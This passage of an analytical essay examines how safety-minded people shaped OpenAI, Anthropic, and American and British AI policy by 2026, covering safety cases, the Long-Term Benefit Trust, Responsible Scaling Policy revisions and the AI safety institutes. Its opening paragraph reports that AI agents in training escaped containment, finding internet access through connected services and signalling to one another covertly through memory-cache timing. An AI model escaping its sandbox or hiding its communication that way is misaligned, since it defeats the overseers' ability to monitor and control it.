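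OpenAI's later actions are harder to attribute to the escape alone. It had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found some form of internet access through almost every service that still connected training systems to the outside. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents communicated by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access and gave its agents a stored copy of web pages to practise on.

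During the pause OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and they are used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release.

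This could matter more than either pause. In June, anyone uneasy about the hacking tests would have had to persuade others that the danger was real. Under a strict safety-case rule, whoever wants to continue has to show that continuing is safe, so a cautious employee needs less courage and political skill to delay the work. It is unclear how strict the rule is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. If the team that wants to run the training also writes the safety case, and the committee sees a summary afterwards, the rule probably won't delay an urgent release.

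The two escapes explain why OpenAI changed something, but not why it chose safety cases and wider monitoring over, say, better firewalls and a public apology. People inside the company had to know about these measures and be ready to write them down quickly, and doing so is safety staff's best claim to have made a difference in 2026. The proposals they made before July would test that claim. If they had already asked for monitoring on every internal test and managers had refused because of the cost, the managers changed their minds because of the attack, and the staff's contribution was to have a plan ready. If nobody had asked, OpenAI could probably have found the same ideas in published research by people who had never worked there.

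## Anthropic: a company founded by people worried about AI risk

Safety-minded people at OpenAI had to persuade a company that depended on Microsoft, investors and staff with shares. Anthropic's seven founders, who had left OpenAI, could choose the first employees, write the first rules and try to bind their successors. If founding an institution shifts outcomes more than joining one, Anthropic should act differently from its rivals when safety hurts its business, and should continue to do so after the founders leave. Nobody can yet test whether the difference would outlast the founders, because all seven are still there.

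### The split from OpenAI

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that before Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter while he was its vice president for research. He is therefore a more likely source than Karnofsky for the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival, but his work on the Charter gave him no control over OpenAI.

He and six colleagues left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in February 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Some of the early money came from people with similar worries. Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety groups, among the first investors. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, held roughly 8%, which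 its bankruptcy estate sold to institutional buyers in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. By then most of the new money came from Amazon and Google.

The Amodeis still distance themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela telling Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology". People can reject the name and still take the same risks seriously. Anthropic has told its investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks.

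Leaving had a downside that admirers of Anthropic seldom consider. If the seven had stayed, OpenAI's directors might have had several senior allies among the staff when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. That month Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the two companies, which would have left one fewer competitor in the race. But seven unhappy executives might not have stayed until 2023, and a merger that depended on removing Altman would probably have collapsed when the staff revolted.

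### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how this differs from an ordinary corporation. In 2022 Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors had to sell, even if they thought he would run it badly (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

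The law permits restraint but does little to require it. Only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, and most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe own no shares. Anthropic acknowledged, when it explained why it had also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, that the legal form lets directors put the public first but makes them answerable only to shareholders.

The Trust is a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that has no monetary value but entitles them to elect a growing share of the seven directors, eventually a majority. They choose their own successors. The company has to notify them before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

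The first trustees included Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zachary Robinson, all with links to EA. All three had left by October 2026, when Anthropic appointed the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. They are eminent and hard to pressure, but none became prominent through concern about AI. Shah, who now chairs the Trust, is the only one of the five original trustees still on it.

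The Trust has also been slow to use its main power. Its appointees first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties, so for at least four months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the founders and the investors.

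In August another trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The move may have been good for the company, but trustees who can hope for a senior job there have a reason not to annoy its managers.

### The promise to pause

The founders' most specific rule was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for such abilities during training, including after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to have stronger safeguards ready for a model that showed them.

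Anthropic's original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards weren't ready. It made an exception for competition only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic loosened the policy gradually. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer had already passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, days before Anthropic first released a model under the third level, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The policy still had some effect. The model came with new filters to block help with biological weapons, which used computing power and sometimes annoyed customers.

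Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training of more powerful models | Delay only in narrow cases, such as when Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
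| Standards for very capable models | Commitments by Anthropic | Largely recommendations for the industry |
| Future safeguards | Conditions for going further | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
| Evidence | Tests against thresholds | Regular risk reports, with outside reviewers in some cases |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's two main reasons for the change. First, catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, the old policy gave staff a reason to convince themselves that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger ruinous costs. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

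The argument about competitors is sound, because a pause gains little when a rival is close behind, but it was just as sound in September 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI and a pause would have delayed nothing. By 2026, however, the models were much closer to the level at which the promise would become hard to keep. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the founders had expected other labs and governments to adopt similar rules, and that the promise stopped making sense when they didn't. That defence is reasonable, but it means the company had promised more than it was willing to do alone.

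Holden Karnofsky led work on the new version. He joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, and he now argues that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. Before joining, he had written in favour of "if-then" commitments, under which a company agrees in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability requires.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy's revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Another critic recalled that employees had described the policy as an explicit promise and urged outsiders to hold the company to it. Some people presumably took jobs at Anthropic, or defended it to sceptics, because of that promise. This somewhat supports the charge that safety-minded people give a lab a better reputation than it deserves.

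Karnofsky's role complicates every view of placement. He is one of the best-known effective altruists in the industry, and he used his influence over a safety rule to remove its central promise. An ordinary executive might have weakened the rule further and left out some of what was offered in return, such as the risk reports. But an ordinary executive might also have failed to persuade worried staff that the change was responsible. Internal drafts would show whether management had already decided to drop the pause when Karnofsky began, and whether he added safeguards or removed them.

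The research on founders suggested that a careful founder's norms might survive a careless successor. Anthropic's promise did not test this, because it ended after 29 months, while the founders who made it were still in charge. The people who write a rule may even find it easier to drop than their successors would, because colleagues trust them to know what the rule was for.

### Refusing the Pentagon

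In the same week that Anthropic gave up the pause, Amodei refused to drop two limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude, which covered domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department, which had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, threatening its sales to other defense contractors. Governments usually reserve such measures for suppliers that might sabotage equipment for a foreign power.

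OpenAI was dealing with the same customer at the same time and signed an agreement within days. It said the agreement contained similar limits, though critics objected that these relied heavily on existing law, which the government can change or reinterpret. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Anthropic's history, because OpenAI had a similar product and faced many of the same expectations from investors but chose differently.

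In hindsight, the refusal was less expensive than it looked. The whole contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026. Many users admired the refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records a ruling in August that the government's designation was unlawful retaliation. But Amodei couldn't have known in February that the courts would help or that customers would stay, and a chief executive who cared only about revenue would probably have settled.

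The refusal's effect is harder to judge. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could both help someone seize power, so the limits concern one of the worst outcomes. However, the department found another supplier, and Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the department relied heavily on Anthropic's technology during its war on Iran. If the refusal made a difference, it may have done so by leading OpenAI to ask for limits it would otherwise have left out. Drafts of OpenAI's agreement from before and after the refusal would show whether this happened.

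### Mythos and the export order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it began general sale of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

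A profit-seeking company would have preferred to sell Mythos at once, but the delay meant Anthropic gave up less than two months of full sales. The selected organisations included large potential customers, and describing a product as too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. The delay was useful only to the extent that, while it lasted, defenders repaired their systems and no rival offered the same ability.

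The practice is also older than Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic worked there at the time, so they may well have brought the practice with them. If so, the people mattered more than the company's structure, and the decision on Mythos is better evidence for placing such people in labs than for founding a new lab.

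An export-control order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 is much weaker evidence about the founders, because any lab that received such an order would have had to comply. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration gives some reason to doubt that officials would have treated an equally capable OpenAI model the same way. If they would not have, the founders' earlier choices may have made the order more likely. Government records comparing the two companies' models would help to answer this.

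After the break-ins that both labs disclosed in July, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic did not. Anthropic may have been right, but the company with safety-minded founders was not the more cautious one in this case.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have often said they want a "race to the top", in which a company that is both careful and successful pushes its rivals to be careful too. If this works, most of the benefit of founding Anthropic would come from changes at other companies.

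Safety policies are the best candidate for an idea that spread from Anthropic to its rivals. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. OpenAI's framework helped to halt much of the work on its Astra model in August 2026, half a year after Anthropic had dropped its own general promise to pause. If OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, the founders' rule had more effect at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

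But OpenAI had other reasons to write a framework. The evaluation group METR had developed and promoted the idea of such policies, and the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Any of these could have been enough to prompt it. Emails from OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 would show whether its staff were responding to Anthropic, the British request or their own concerns.

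California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish documents of this kind, so the practice no longer depends on any founder's goodwill. The habit of publishing a policy has spread more reliably than the promise to stop. Anthropic has narrowed its version of that promise, OpenAI left its version out of the document it wrote to satisfy those laws, and rivals can copy these changes too.

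The other question is whether Anthropic sped up the race. Supporters point out that it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Reporters later found that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's managers to hurry. Anthropic did hold back, but OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do, and the existence of a strong competitor seems to have been enough to make it move faster.

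Any restraint of this kind has since faded. By late 2025 Anthropic had 32% of the business market for large language models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. Amodei compared the new tools to a car whose top speed had risen from 60 miles an hour to 200. He suggested driving at perhaps 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and spending the rest of the gain on safety.

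In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's plan as using AI to build better AI because it believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He adds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

A fair estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up AI development has to include what its founders and investors would have done otherwise. Without Anthropic, many of its researchers would have kept improving OpenAI's models, and much of Amazon's and Google's money would have paid for AI somewhere else. The net speedup is therefore smaller than the company's size suggests. It is probably still positive, because two competing labs tend to move faster than one. Whether better safety practices outweigh the speedup depends on how dangerous it turns out to be for AI to advance months sooner.

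### What the flotation did to the Trust

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and the market valued it at $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes new rules that protect Anthropic well from outside investors. An entity owned by the seven founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that the founders decide by majority how to use it. Any four of them can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

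The Trust's formal majority of four directors out of seven is less secure than it appears. The Trust elects three directors freely, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that this director can't take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust elected all four directors before the flotation, so it can no longer freely choose the one who would decide a close vote.

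The rules for abolishing the Trust changed too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could do it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it now takes all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. A single founder can therefore stop investors from abolishing the Trust, but the founders could abolish it together with the staff's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that this might happen in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests.

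The staff would have strong reasons to take the founders' side. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. OpenAI's employees were defending far smaller sums when they forced Altman's return. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so each would still have at least $4 billion if they kept their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. Many employees have also promised shares to charity, which could make them less greedy or give them an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

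Supporters of the structure can reply that the founders have more reason to protect the mission than a pension fund does, and that Amodei promised on the day of the flotation to take as long as safety required. Critics answer that the company has arranged things so that nobody can hold him to that promise. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the founders and the Trust together hold the real power, so outsiders can only decide whether to trust them. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued before the flotation that the mission needs mechanisms to support it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company already losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

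When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the members of its board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in President Trump's first White House. OpenAI's equivalent committee had just added Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. Narasimhan knows a lot about proving that a dangerous product is safe before selling it, and he may turn out to be better at overseeing safety. But by late 2026, the lab with someone deeply worried about AI on its safety committee was OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left.

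The Trust matters most once most of the founders have left, because their special share then disappears and the Trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. By then, earlier trustees will have chosen the current ones, perhaps over several rounds of succession. If the trustees delay a profitable model that a new chief executive wants to sell, and Anthropic loses its lead as a result, the founders will have achieved something that no employee could have. If the trustees approve every release, it will be hard to tell whether the models were safe or the trustees no longer shared the founders' worry.

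Evidence could come sooner from a disagreement among the present leaders. Board minutes might show the Trust's directors winning a delay that the Amodeis opposed. Or they might show the Amodeis resisting directors who wanted to move faster, which would mean the company's caution still depends on those two people holding their jobs and very little on the rules they wrote.

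## Safety-minded officials in the American and British governments

Anthropic's founders protected their rules with a special share that lets them outvote other shareholders. Government officials have no similar protection, because the next elected government can cancel the last one's decisions. In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced an institute to test advanced AI, and both hired people who took the worst outcomes seriously. Three years later the American institute had no permanent director, had stopped publishing research and had about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

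Before either institute existed, safety-minded people in Washington had already worked on a larger decision, about who could buy advanced computer chips.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Companies train advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of them, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment from a few allied countries. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for selling such chips to anyone in China. The rules also restricted chip-making machines and their parts, as well as work by Americans for Chinese companies that make advanced chips.

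A history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that interviewed many of the officials, traces the controls to a small group around the National Security Council (NSC). Several members came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University founded by Jason Matheny. Matheny took a senior technology post in the White House, and his CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology. The group expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power, so it thought a small early restriction would have large effects later.

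A cabinet-level committee approved the group's strategy by the summer of 2021, and a first set of controls was ready late that year. Then the Treasury objected that China would catch up anyway, and that America would have more leverage if Chinese companies still depended on its technology. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was inclined to agree. Nvidia and other companies lobbied against the controls in what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden sided with the NSC. One official said China's angry reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 finally "enabled us to pull the trigger".

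Critics on the left see effective altruism's influence in this. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that longtermists had quietly pressed the White House for years to take a harder line. The connections are real. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Matheny also hired Ben Buchanan, a CSET cybersecurity expert, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the controls.

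But most of the group had reasons for the controls that any national security hawk could share. Chhabra described the policy as pushing back in a "tech war" that China had waged for decades. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the controls made sense even to someone who doubted that very powerful AI was coming, and that officials had justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons research and codebreaking. Matheny, who had the clearest links to EA, left the White House in June 2022, four months before the controls took effect.

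Washington had also been tightening its restrictions for years, as *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022) describes. The government first stopped American companies from selling chips to the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei. When Huawei bought from factories in Taiwan and South Korea instead, Washington extended the ban to factories anywhere that used American technology. In 2018 it persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. By 2022 officials were already debating a ban on all advanced AI chips, partly because the Chinese army had been buying them through intermediaries.

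Some further controls would therefore probably have come under almost any president. In 2021, a commission reporting to Congress had recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. But Matheny was one of the commission's fifteen members, so its recommendation was not fully independent of the officials discussed here.

The group probably had the most influence on the timing and scope of the controls. Buchanan is proud that they arrived before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people in government cared about AI. If other officials would have imposed the same controls two years later, the group added two years of controls. It added more if waiting would have made them impossible. ChinaTalk's host recalled that Nvidia was worth about $500 billion when the group was at work, compared with $5 trillion by late 2025, and a company worth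 ten times as much can lobby much harder.

Later events make that possibility more plausible. The Wire China (2025) reported that under President Trump export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations, specialists were leaving the Commerce Department, and tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. Trump also withdrew a broader chip rule Biden had issued in January 2025, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip in China in return for a share of the revenue. The 2022 controls work through licences, so a president can loosen them without repealing them.

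It is less clear whether the controls made a catastrophe less likely. Buchanan says a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". The controls may also have made China less willing to join the kind of international agreement that Greenblatt's Plan A depends on. They did not keep Chinese developers far behind, since by July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed competitively with some of the world's leading models, according to NDTV. Without the controls, Kimi K3 might have come sooner or been better.

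Buchanan remembers Matheny asking whether the team could find ten more opportunities as big as the chip controls. They later did something similar for biological equipment, but Buchanan knows of nothing else on that scale. Supporters of placement who cite the controls may therefore be citing its best result in government, and most officials will never work on anything comparable.

### Who wrote the 2023 executive order

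On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section, on the most dangerous models, applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the government about the training, the security around it and the results of safety tests. These requirements relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry (Covington, 2023).

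Matheny was running RAND by then. Days before the signing, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The size of RAND's contribution is in dispute. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

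Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is weaker evidence of influence than he suggests, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. The White House presumably had a draft by then, so the official may have been recommending ideas it had already accepted. Cruz was also hostile to the order, which he presented as a plan to control speech. Successive drafts of the fourth section, with the name of whoever proposed each change, would show where the recommendations came from.

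Many other people shaped the order. Buchanan, who had become the White House's special adviser on AI, said in an interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024) that the order made the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights more concrete. A team led by the sociologist Alondra Nelson had produced the Blueprint. ABC News reports that Barack Obama consulted companies, campaigners and academics on the administration's behalf, and that Biden was involved throughout.

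Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI without RAND. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs among the dangers, and Nelson's team and many others had been working on such problems for years. The leading labs had also promised that summer to test their models and share information about risks. The duty to report very large training runs is the part most likely to reflect the influence of safety-minded drafters, because it treats computing power as a warning sign of danger before anyone has been harmed. A different group of advisers might have left such reporting voluntary.

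Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned in a paper on AI and disinformation that a new president could overturn it, and suggested that Congress consider a more permanent measure. Congress passed no such law, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

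Some effects may have lasted longer than the text. Buchanan says the government probably hired more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024. If most of them stayed, later administrations inherited much more expertise than Biden did, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

### Christiano at the American institute

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In April 2024 NIST named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, as The Federalist (2024) noted in a hostile article.

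Some NIST staff had objected before the appointment became official. The Daily Beast cites a VentureBeat report, based on anonymous sources, of a "mutiny brewing" after employees learned that Raimondo was rushing Christiano into the job despite his alarming estimates of the danger from AI. Christiano took the post, and no public wave of resignations followed.

The objection still had some substance. Companies and courts trust NIST because they expect it to measure things without taking sides, a norm much older than the AI Safety Institute. A scientist who thinks a colleague has already decided that AI is dangerous may doubt that colleague's tests. Christiano's supporters could answer that very few people knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities and that most of them had learned because they were worried, so excluding everyone with strong views would have excluded much of the expertise.

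In the counterfactual formula, Christiano's d was probably high, because a typical NIST scientist would have paid less attention to the risk of losing control of AI. His s was limited, because he could design tests and explain the results, but the companies took part voluntarily and the institute could not stop a release.

Unlike the executive order, Christiano's involvement outlasted Biden. He was still advising the American government in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board.

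### A new name and a new plan

In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. CAISI kept the job of testing advanced models.

The administration's AI Action Plan, its main statement on AI, was published that July and gave CAISI a part in testing models for national security risks. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who suited the new administration, had joined the White House in April as a senior adviser and helped write it. He told The Ringer (2026) that he spent most of his time on the plan and its accompanying orders. Matheny's group had similar access in 2021, but someone with Matheny's expertise and no standing among Republicans would have had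 little chance of doing Ball's job in 2025.

The plan also recommended closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment, which Buchanan had wanted to do under Biden. Buchanan said the administration had still not done so by late 2025. Presidents from both parties had therefore received much the same advice from different people, and the delay probably had more to do with industry and trade talks than with who gave the advice.

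### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He was gone within a week, and accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The Hill said the White House pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

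The second and third accounts fit the timing, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and was still in conflict with the administration. They also suggest that the trouble was Burns's former employer rather than effective altruism, which the administration began to campaign against publicly only in September. Burns's years at a frontier lab had given him the knowledge the job required but also made him unacceptable to the people who could dismiss him.

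His replacement, Chris Fall, had a doctorate in neuroscience. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to the Financial Express. His record doesn't suggest special concern about AI catastrophe, but there is no evidence that he did the job badly.

It may not have mattered much which of them had the job. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for nearly three weeks. Fall held talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) attributes the important decisions to more senior people. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter that imposed the controls. When Amazon became worried about the safety of Anthropic's models,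 it contacted Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped reopen communication with the company after Bessent told her how Mythos could affect banks.

Other officials also bypassed CAISI. On 2 June Trump signed an order that directed agencies to assess AI's hacking abilities and share information about software weaknesses, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The order gave CAISI no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of such weaknesses, and did not name CAISI as a participant. A director who feared the worst outcomes as much as Christiano does would have had the same difficulty getting involved in this work.

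Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Curi and Caputo that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over in the meantime.

### What was left by November

Raman was still doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had a budget of $10 million a year. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had begun to ask why in August. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

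Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI attention and money, and both could happen. The clearest sign of CAISI's independence would be a published test that embarrassed an American company on good terms with the president. The assessments it had published earlier in the year of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not require it to criticise such a company.

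By then, policy had moved to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no authority from Congress. The next president could therefore abolish it as easily as Trump repealed Biden's order.

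CAISI kept its access to the labs, and gained access to more of them the month after the president dismissed its director. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it examine their unreleased models, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its hacking ability. In July the centre was still examining unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

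The measures that survived gave the new administration something it already wanted. Testing helps officials judge threats from hackers and Chinese rivals, and the companies agree to it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Chip controls appeal to China hawks in both parties, although Trump has been willing to trade them away. The duty to report large training runs had no supporters in the new government, and many Republicans associated it with Biden and with censorship. Officials who want a measure to last should probably consider who in the other party would want to keep it.

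### Britain's taskforce

Britain began a few months before the United States. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

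Its senior recruits took the danger seriously but differed in their links to effective altruism:

- Ian Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times that April urging companies to slow down the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, but was not a prominent figure in EA.
- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, has the clearest connection. Leung helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which received money from Open Philanthropy, spoke at EA conferences, and then worked on governance at OpenAI.
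- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That background shows concern about AI risk, and says little about Irving's view of the movement.

Hogarth reported that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher that June. Whoever hired the next few dozen could influence the institute's methods and culture for years. Few civil servants had the contacts to recruit senior people from the labs, so Hogarth was probably hard to replace in those first months.

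It is less clear that Hogarth changed the taskforce's purpose. The April announcement put more weight on helping Britain build and adopt AI than on safety, but by June the government was emphasising safety research. The change came at about the time of Hogarth's appointment, but ministers may have chosen a worried investor because they had already decided to prioritise safety. In May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and researchers were signing public warnings about extinction. Minutes from May 2023 would show whether the decision came before the appointment.

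### Why the British institute lasted

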